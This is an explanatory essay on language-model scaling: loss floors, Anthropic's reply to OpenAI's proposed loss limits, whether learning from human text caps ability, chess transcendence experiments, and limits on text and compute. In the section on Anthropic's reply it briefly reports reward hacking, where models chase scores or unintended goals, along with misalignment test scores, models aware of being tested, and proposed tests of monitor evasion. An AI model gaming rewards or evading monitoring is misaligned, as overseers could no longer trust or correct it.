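As the error rate falls, the chance of success stays near zero for a long time, then climbs quickly and finally levels off near 100%. Counting only finished solutions therefore gives an S-shaped curve, and the steep part can look like a new ability appearing suddenly, even if the error rate has fallen smoothly throughout. Open problems in mathematics are an extreme case, because one false step usually invalidates a proof. This could be why OpenAI's results came in quick succession at a loss of about 0.76. In practice the steps are not independent,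 and a model that checks its work can repair some mistakes. This raises the chance of success at a given error rate, but doesn't make the relation a straight line.

The arithmetic also explains why nobody could predict the abilities from the loss. The average loss over a large body of code doesn't show which tokens are decisive for a task, how much the model will improve on those tokens, or how many of them it must get right in a row, and a forecaster would need to know all three.

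### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki published the losses to support a policy he wants developers to adopt. They would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay below each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it.

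Kaplan's curve runs from the first Claude of 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has both a much lower loss and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, so loss and ability improved together in this case.

In other cases they did not. Kaplan set the losses beside Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

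| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models show how far reinforcement learning can raise ability at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. A limit on how low loss can go would therefore have ruled out GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show a smaller rise in ability of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

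Lower loss still seems to have brought some gain in ability. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o uses the long reasoning of o1 and o3, so they are the fairest pair for judging pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. The comparison is rough because the two models also differed in their later training.

The sizes of these gaps are also somewhat uncertain. The index estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, assuming that scores on all benchmarks follow an S-curve of the same general shape. Ten points near 130 may not be the same amount of ability as ten points near 150. The order of the models is more reliable, and Kaplan's objection requires only the order.

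Kaplan has further reasons to reject a limit on loss alone. Developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. They would also have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. Kaplan points out that Anthropic's models with larger-scale pretraining have scored lower for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He adds that these scores are harder to interpret because the models are increasingly aware of being tested. Lorica notes that Anthropic also expects developers held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

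Kaplan instead proposes combining benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He also wants companies to wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor.

Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, and many with far fewer. According to 机器之心, some of these models advanced the frontier of ability. A model's training computation is therefore also an unreliable guide to its ability.

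Ability can also improve faster while loss barely changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when reasoning models were on the rise and OpenAI's loss was almost flat. nostalgebraist traces this acceleration to OpenAI's models alone in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling in their rate of improvement in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

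In 2026 the mismatch reversed, as OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster while two capability indexes kept to their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation that METR researchers offered on 5 December, which is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model may write thousands of tokens before answering a benchmark question. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

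### From a loss floor to an ability ceiling

It is tempting to reason that loss cannot fall below its floor, that ability depends on loss, and that ability must therefore stop rising when loss reaches the floor. Kaplan's figures rule out the simple version of this argument. Ability depends on at least three things, which one can write as

P = f(L, r, c),

where L is the loss of the base model, r the reinforcement learning that follows and c the inference compute. The floor limits only L. Anyone who wants to derive a ceiling on P must also show that ability stops rising as r and c grow, and no measurement of pretraining loss can show that.

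Even with r and c fixed, a floor on loss does not necessarily limit ability. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a body of text are decisive steps whose right answers follow from what came before. If a model gets each of them wrong with a small probability ε, these steps add about 0.01 × ε to its loss. At an error rate of 1%, they add 0.0001. Halving the error rate lowers the loss by 0.00005, which is too little to see on any published chart.

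The effect on long tasks is much larger. A model with an error rate of ε per step has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, 139 at 0.5% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete with the same chance of success. In this example, the loss settles at a finite floor while the task length grows without limit. This would fit Pachocki's expectation of larger leaps near the floor.

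Real models might not keep reducing such errors. A shortage of data, or a limit on what a transformer can compute, might hold the error rate at 1% permanently. The longest task of this kind that a model could complete half the time would then be about 69 steps, and the errors that set this limit would account for only 0.0001 of the loss.

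## Whether learning from human text limits a model to human ability

Learning from human text does not in itself stop a model from becoming much better than people, though many people conclude that it does. Small language models already beat people at predicting text, and chess models have outplayed everyone whose games they learned from. A perfect predictor of human text would have to know more than any of the people who wrote it, but real models are far from perfect, and nearly everything they learn in pretraining comes from human writing. A narrower argument for a limit holds up better. A base model tends to show the ability of whatever kind of writer its prompt suggests, and averaging many writers removes their mistakes without adding new ideas.

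### The argument from imitation

The argument in *On the future of language models* has four steps:

1. The text used in pretraining records what people have written, and with it much of what humanity knows.
2. Pretraining adjusts the weights only to make the model match this text better.
3. A model that matched it perfectly would write as people do.
4. Its abilities would then be those that people show in their writing, so progress should slow near the best human performance.

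Cotton-Barratt thinks it is a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range for abilities that a model gets from people, such as knowledge of the law and skill at strategic advice. Cotton-Barratt was responding to the common argument that nothing is special about the human level, so a technology that approaches it quickly will soon be far past it. Cotton-Barratt accepts that argument for abilities that belong to the training process, such as learning a language or generalising from patterns.

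The argument assumes that people wrote the text models learn from, which is only mostly true. The internet also contains games between chess engines, weather readings, server logs and DNA sequences. People put this material online, but human ability doesn't limit how well a model could learn to predict it. To predict an engine's moves as well as possible, a model would have to play about as well as the engine.

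Most training text does come from people, though, and the harder question is whether matching their text takes only their abilities.

### Predicting a text can demand more than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text takes more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The author only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to find the factors, which is extremely hard for large numbers. If the first factor has 20 digits, a predictor that can only guess incurs a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit, or 46 in total, while one that could factor the product would incur almost none.

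Ordinary writing has the same asymmetry. An author may spend days revising a paragraph, but the model must predict each token in one pass through the network. To predict text well, a model must also predict which mistakes a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who reproduces the errors of the person she plays but need not be prone to them herself.

Text also describes things that its author could not have predicted. Scientists have to run an experiment to learn what they report in a paper's results section, and a news story may describe an event that surprised everybody. A model that understood the chemistry or politics better than the authors did would predict these passages better than they could have beforehand. Some of these outcomes are unpredictable even in principle and contribute to the loss floor, but knowledge that no author had would improve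 predictions of the rest.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human. Critics in the comments objected that this compares unlike things. They argued that people also face tasks nobody performs perfectly, so the task of being human leaves room to improve beyond human ability too. Yudkowsky's defenders took him to mean only that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, and he confirmed that reading.

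Predicting human text is harder than imitating it, so a model still has more to learn once it writes as well as people. That doesn't show that models will learn it. For example, lists of factored numbers are so rare that learning to factor would barely change a model's average loss, and a single pass through the network probably has too few steps for the calculation anyway. Cotton-Barratt agrees that prediction is harder than imitation and that an ideal predictor would exceed people. The disagreement is over how close a real network can get to that ideal.

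### How well people predict the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two online games that measured how well people do at the task used in pretraining. In one, 60 people guessed the most likely next token in passages of web text and saw the true token after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data. Even a model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant.

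Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens explain part of the gap between people and models, since people don't divide text into the pieces that a model uses. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably.

Accuracy ignores how confident a predictor is, so the other game tried to measure people's perplexity. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. Writing h(y) for the probability that a person gives to the true token y, and h(x) for the probability of any token x, we have

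h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)],

because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. If someone thinks "tea" and "cocoa" are each half as likely as "coffee" and nothing else is possible, the probability of "coffee" is 1/(1 + ½ + ½), or one half. The researchers didn't need every comparison, since the likeliest tokens contribute most of the sum. They used GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, to pick the alternatives, and collected 1,640 comparisons.

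People had worse perplexity than GPT-2 small. This result is weaker than the one on accuracy because it depends on people giving well-calibrated probabilities. Some players found the scoring confusing, and the website offered only 11 levels of confidence. The method also tends to underestimate loss, by up to half a bit in a check on language models, but Shlegeris and colleagues found much larger differences than that between people and models. They also rejected an older, better figure for people, a perplexity of about 12 per word. Other researchers had estimated it from ratings of how human various sentences sounded, by extrapolating far beyond the models they tested.

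The models' lead in predicting text has become a problem for psychologists who want to use them as models of human reading. People read predictable words faster, so a language model's probabilities should help explain reading times. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Oh and Linzen describe how this relation then reversed, as models became much better than readers at predicting text.

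They attribute this to two kinds of memory. A model trained on trillions of words gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't know or have forgotten where he was born. A transformer also keeps everything in its context available. When a long passage is repeated, it can predict the repeated words with probabilities close to one, which people can't do. Probabilities from models with less training data, or with restricted access to earlier words, fit human reading times better.

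If memory accounts for most of the lead, models can be superhuman at prediction without being superhuman at reasoning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that models may have beaten humans in the experiments of Shlegeris and colleagues because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

### What a model shows and what it could do

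Yudkowsky's actress analogy also explains why a model's writing can look human when its abilities are greater. A base model continues a text in the way its training makes most likely. If the text is a schoolchild's poor essay, the most likely continuation is just as poor, even if the model could write a better one. Training on human text may therefore limit a model's displayed ability more than its actual ability.

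Chess is well suited to studying the difference because players have ratings and a strong program can judge each move. The language model in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) learned to predict the text of recorded games. The text did not state how good the players were, but the researchers could roughly estimate their skill from the numbers inside the network. A small classifier trained on those numbers was much better at distinguishing players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 than the same classifier trained on numbers from an untrained network. The researchers suspect that the model computes several possible moves and uses its estimate of skill to choose among them.

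*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses Maia-2, a chess network that takes a player's rating as an input. Changing the rating while keeping the position and weights fixed often turns a mistake into the best move. A bad move at a low rating therefore doesn't mean that the network can't find a better one. But the settings correspond to human ratings, so the experiment demonstrates hidden ability only up to the level of strong human players.

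Some researchers have looked for hidden mathematical ability in base models by changing how the models choose their answers. The usual method is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At temperature τ, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of one half, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 11%. Near zero, the model always takes the most likely token.

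*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) applied the same sharpening to whole answers, which can give very different results from sharpening single tokens. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has a probability of 40% and leads to one answer, or with B, which has a probability of 60% and leads to six answers with 10% each. With a power of 4, the program chooses B about 84% of the time if only the first token is sharpened. If whole answers are sharpened, it chooses A about 98% of the time, because A leads to the likeliest complete answer. Exact calculation is impossible for long texts, so the paper approximated it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. With this method and no further training, base models matched or sometimes beat models that had undergone reinforcement learning.

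Later work found smaller gains. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the method raised three base models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored another 8 to 12 points higher. On harder problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 13.8% with the method and 13.3% when it always chose the most likely token. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that sharpening whole answers beats sampling at a low temperature only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well. Base models have some ability that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out, but these results give no reason to think they have a great deal of it.

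### Chess models that beat their teachers

A stricter test of the imitation argument is to train a model only on people of limited ability and see whether it can surpass all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, did this with games from the chess website Lichess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games one character at a time, without showing them a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

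The researchers then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The first model was therefore about 450 to 500 points stronger than the best players in its training data, and under the standard rating formula, a player with that advantage should take well over 90% of the points. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

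Temperature made the difference. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model behaves as if it picked one of the players at random before every move and copied that player. If every player is equally likely to be picked in every position, the model's average result is the average of theirs, which can't be better than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this. A low temperature makes the model choose the move the players as a group would choose most often, which amounts to a vote.

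The vote helped most in a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder. If different players blunder in different places, the majority will avoid most blunders.

### When a vote helps

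Take three judges who each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With five such judges the figure is 68%, and with 101 it is about 98%. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, a hundred of them are no better than one. And if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further.

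With more than two options, a vote can pick the right one even when most voters are wrong. Suppose 30% of players find the best move in a position and 10% make each of seven different mistakes. The best move still gets the most votes, so a model at a temperature near zero plays it every time. But if 40% of players make the same mistake, the model makes it every time too, and does worse than a player chosen at random.

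Scattered errors therefore matter, and Zhang and colleagues think their third model failed because the errors in its training games weren't scattered enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. To check this, they measured how varied the moves were in positions that occurred often. Variety was greatest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and smallest in those of players rated up to 1500, as it should be if their explanation is right. This is weak evidence, since it compares only three collections of games and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

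The size of the network may also have mattered. Both successful models stopped at a rating of about 1500, so 50 million parameters may be too few to play much better from the text of a game. *Chessformer* (2026) makes this plausible, because its larger networks predicted strong players' moves much better. They predicted weak players' moves only slightly better, because those moves are so inconsistent that accuracy seems to level off at about 50%. Training a larger model on the same games by players rated up to 1500 would help to tell the two explanations apart.

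A model that imitates one consistent teacher has little to gain from following the majority choice, because the teacher's choices rarely differ. In *From Imitation to Interaction* (2026), a network learned the card game Schnapsen from recorded games of a program that searches ahead. The network did not become better than such programs, and training it on records from a deeper search hardly helped. A network that learned by playing won most of its matches against them. The imitating network couldn't search during a game, though, so a lack of varied teachers may not be the only reason it failed.

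Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that a low temperature also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the text, so the result supports the idea that a low temperature removes errors, but not that the models surpassed those people.

### Choosing the right writer and combining several

Voting treats all writers alike, but lawyers write more about law than about cryptography. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and 20% in the other's, a model that copies this text at a temperature of 1 scores

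0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

The model outscores both people without any vote, because it mostly copies the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on cryptography. If both people wrote the same amount about every subject, the model would score 70% again.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this effect, which they call skill selection, from the removal of errors by voting. They created a large set of facts about fictional people and places, invented writers who each knew some of the facts, and trained small language models on what these writers produced. Because the facts were fictional, the models couldn't have learned them beforehand.

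In the voting setup, each writer had random false beliefs. With 100 writers who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but was only about as accurate as a single writer at a temperature of 1. In the selection setup, the writers specialized in different subjects. Even when each writer knew just 1% of all the facts, a model could come close to perfect accuracy if there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

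Keeping different skills apart had a similar benefit in models trained on real chess players' games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) trained separate networks on the games of individual grandmasters and added a component that selects which to use in each position. The combination played better against Stockfish than a single network made by averaging the separate networks' weights. It also beat a version of the same design in which the researchers shuffled the players' games at random, so the gain did not come just from having more networks.

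Abreu and colleagues then tested a harder task, in which a model had to combine two facts when no writer knew both. For example, one writer knows where a person was born, another knows who governs that town, and the model has to name who governs the person's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, against 20% for simple guessing strategies. It could recall nearly all the separate facts, so the difficulty lay in combining them. More varied wording in the training text raised the figure to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. Writing it out makes the task easier because at least one writer knew the answer to each step.

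Combining knowledge takes a model beyond any individual writer, and joining facts from separate fields can produce conclusions that nobody has drawn. This seriously weakens the claim that no model can exceed its sources. It is less clear how far large models can take this, because tests that use invented facts in simple sentences are very different from scientific research.

### Ideas that none of the writers had

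Averaging over many writers can let a model produce an argument that none of them ever completed, just as the chess models played games that none of their teachers could have played. A writer who gets 5% of the steps wrong will almost never complete an argument of 100 steps without a mistake. But if the most common choice among many such writers is right at every step, a model that always follows it will get the whole argument right every time.

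Yet each step is still one that the writers favoured. A vote can't select an option that nobody chose, and a low temperature suppresses rare insights as much as rare mistakes. If 60% of players choose an obvious move and 1% see a brilliant one, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 is 60 times as likely to play the obvious move as the brilliant one. At a temperature of one half it is 3,600 times as likely, and near zero it practically never plays the brilliant move. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

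A model needs another source for such ideas. It might generalise beyond its training text, or try many unlikely options and learn which ones work, as in reinforcement learning. Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

Even an ideal predictor might not output a new idea that it could work out. Cotton-Barratt expects that it would have a good sense of which scientific theories could plausibly come next, and that careful prompting might elicit some of this knowledge. But if a text began to describe a radically new kind of physics, the predictor would probably treat it as fiction or a mistake, since such texts usually are.

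One way to test whether a model can produce new ideas is to train it only on old text and ask it for something people discovered later. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They suggest testing whether models like it could arrive at later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 account of a general computing machine.

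Their early results are modest. The researchers gave a series of such models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Larger models did steadily better, but every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the function that undoes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

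These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the old text contains many scanning errors, so their failures are weak evidence of what prediction alone could achieve at full scale. A success could also be misleading, because some later material slipped into the training text, and the 13-billion-parameter model can give a few details about the Second World War. OpenAI's results on open mathematics problems don't settle the matter either, because leading models also learn from rewards, and nobody can tell from the results how much of the new mathematics came from imitation.

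## How far text and computing power can stretch

The supply of human text is limited, even if learning from it doesn't hold models to human ability. Chips, electricity and money are limited too, and a shortage of any of them could halt progress while the scaling law still predicted further gains. By the end of 2026, researchers had found several ways to get more out of a fixed amount of text, and Anthropic had revealed that most of its recent models took less computing power than outsiders assumed.

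On a chart of progress over time, a shortage of text or computing power looks much like a ceiling. In the Chinchilla example, a hundredfold increase in computation halves the gap between a model's loss and the floor. Developers who quadruple their computation every year halve the gap every 3.3 years. If growth slows to 20% a year, halving it takes 25 years and the chart looks flat, although the relation between computation and loss hasn't changed. New supplies would speed up progress again, which they couldn't do at a true ceiling.

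### How much human text there is

The best-known estimate of how much text the searchable web holds comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they later revised with figures for 2024. They used Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a proxy for the searchable web. Pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive, average 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the total is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Each of these inputs is uncertain, and a simulation over their full ranges gave a central estimate of 510 trillion.

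A second method estimated the amount of text on the web from how much people upload, rather than from web pages. Internet users uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and adding up the yearly amounts gives a total for the whole web, including pages that search engines don't list.

| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Searchable web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
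| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not given |
| Video | 1,350 | not given |

Much of this text is repetitive or worthless for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team treated as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times, for instance, gives about 300 trillion. Epoch AI, where several members of the team worked, gives the same figure for the effective stock of public human text, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

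The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the full stock of 300 trillion in just under four years, so the central forecast for using it up is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The stock would run out sooner if developers train smaller models on more text than the scaling law recommends, as many do because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI expects it to run out by 2027 if they use five times the recommended amount of text, and by 2025 if they use a hundred times.

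The forecast has already changed once. The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better for training than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm, so the estimated stock grew many times over. Similar findings could push back the new date.

Laboratories rarely publish the size of their training sets, so it is hard to tell whether they have reached the limit. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That would put some of them within the range for the whole stock of text, but such totals may include repeated text and text written by other models.

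Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which gives an indirect indication of how much text they used. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that some Claude models got about 60 tokens for each parameter they use at a time, which would mean 32 trillion tokens. To train on 300 trillion tokens with the same computation, a model could use no more than 56 billion parameters at a time. Most of these models therefore probably came nowhere near using up the public web, though they may well have used up the best parts of it.

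### What the formula gives for 300 trillion tokens

The 2022 scaling law puts a number on what a shortage of text would cost. With unlimited parameters, the term for model size disappears and only the floor and the data term remain:

L = 1.69 + 410.7 / (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.04 = 1.73.

Chinchilla's predicted loss was 1.94. An infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens would close about 85% of the gap between that loss and the floor, the loss predicted for unlimited model size and data. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, limited data would add even less, 0.01, to a floor of 1.82. With either set of constants, running out of text seems to raise the loss only slightly.

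A difference of 0.04 in loss may mean a substantial difference in ability, since it is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's code. The calculation also extends a curve fitted to at most 500 billion tokens out to 300 trillion. It treats every token as new and equally useful, although the 300 trillion include repeated readings of the same text. It covers only text prediction, so it leaves out what a model learns from pictures, rewards or checking its own work.

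No developer can build a model with infinite parameters. Epoch AI used the same formula to estimate how much developers could gain by enlarging the model while the amount of text stays fixed. Enlarging the model this way could help as much as increasing computation up to about a hundredfold with enough text to match. Beyond that, further enlargement brings almost no improvement.

### Reading the same text again

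*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) is the standard work on repeating training text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, it found that repetition can make up for losing up to 75% of the text, so a developer with only a quarter of the text can go over it four times and do about as well. Each further pass helps less, and under the law fitted in that paper, repetition can at most match having 3 to 15 times the original amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues used five times as their upper limit because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of passes.

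In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They think developers will probably face this situation, because the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and web text by about 3%. They worked at a small scale, training models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, far larger models than the scaling law recommends for so little text.

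With the usual methods, the models began to overfit after too many passes, memorising their training text while their loss on new text rose. The 2023 law does not account for this, since under it loss keeps falling with every pass. Larger models also overfit, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss Kim and colleagues reached with these methods was 3.75.

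Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the customary one. With it, larger models were better again, and their losses followed

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The 3.43 is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on these 200 million tokens.

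Their second remedy was to train several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and average their predictions. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave a loss below 3.43, the limit a single model approaches as its size grows. One explanation is that each model learns different regularities in the text, and the average combines them.

| Method on 200 million tokens | Loss | Worth how much more text |
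|---|---|---|
| Best result with customary settings | 3.75 | 1 |
| One model, strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| Many models with 300 million parameters, unlimited number | 3.27 | not given |
| Many models, unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last three losses are extrapolations, but most of the gain doesn't depend on them. A group of five models that were actually trained, each with 1.4 billion parameters, gave the same improvement as 3.75 times the text.

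With the same 200 million tokens, models of unlimited size or number thus reach three different limits, depending on the training method. When the customary curve turned upwards, other methods could still get more out of the text. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that with more text all the methods improve at nearly the same rate, towards floors between 1.89 and 1.96. The better methods therefore make better use of scarce text but probably don't lower the floor.

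If the factor of 5.2 held at full scale, 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 1,550 trillion. If training sets kept growing at their old rate, that would postpone the shortage by just under two years. Under the 2022 formula, the final loss would fall only from 1.726 to 1.713. But the largest experiment used nearly 200,000 times less text than is available on the public web, so assuming that the factor holds at full scale is a bold extrapolation.

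The method may matter sooner for specialised text, because developers who want a particular skill often have far less text to work with than the whole web. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text, and averaged eight versions of it. The combined model scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the collection.

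### Text that models write

Running eight models for every answer takes a lot of computing power, so Kim and colleagues had a group of eight write new text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The small model kept 83% of the group's advantage. Text written by a model is called synthetic data, and developers could in principle produce as much of it as they like.

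The known danger is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. If each model learns only from the output of the one before, quality declines and rare things disappear first. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is "quince" and that each model learns from 10,000 words written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain "quince". The next model then doesn't learn the word, and later models can't recover it.

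A simpler example shows how keeping the real data helps. A program has to learn one number, the average height in a country, from n measurements, and the variance of its estimate is v. The program then generates n artificial heights around its estimate, and a second program learns from these alone. It inherits the first program's error and adds one of its own, so after t generations the variance is t × v. Now let each generation keep all the earlier data, real and artificial, and add a new batch of the same size. The batch from generation t makes up only 1/t of the total, and the variance becomes

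v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.65 × v. After a hundred generations it is 1.63 × v, compared with 100 × v if each generation discards the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that language models also avoid collapse when synthetic text accumulates alongside real text. Kim and colleagues object that this work didn't hold the amounts of data and computation equal, so it can't show how much the synthetic text is worth.

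The variance doesn't fall below v in either version. Artificial heights contain no information about the population that wasn't in the original measurements, and a model can't learn from unchecked synthetic text who won an election that the text's sources never mention. Synthetic text can still help a model make better use of the information it has. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a model with 300 million parameters generated text for a new model of the same size, which also trained on the real tokens. The new model did better than the first and matched the 3.43 predicted for an infinitely large single model. This may be because training a model from a new random start on another model's text resembles averaging the two models.

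Checked synthetic data is different because the check adds information. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. If it writes 100 solutions and trains on all of them, about 90 of its training examples are wrong. If a reliable checker discards the failures, the next model trains only on the ten or so correct solutions and can learn which of the first model's methods lead to right answers. That information comes from running the program or verifying the proof, not from the first model's own probabilities.

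The checker can make some mistakes, but they add up quickly when most attempts fail. If 10 of every 100 solutions are good and the checker accepts all of them, along with 5% of the bad ones, only 69% of the training set is correct. This may be why Epoch AI, when it made its forecast, found synthetic data reliably useful only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where checking is easy. Historical interpretation and business strategy have no equivalent of a proof checker, so shortages of human text would probably last longest in such fields.

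### Chips, power and money

Stretching text takes computing power, which has more familiar limits. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so You thought such a run would have been "pretty irresponsible" and expected none before 2027.

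Earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. A company would have to expand its capacity tenfold each year to repeat that every two years, which You considers unrealistic. Repeating it every three years would still take nearly a fivefold expansion each year. Giant models could therefore be expected to arrive more slowly whatever their quality, and GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5.

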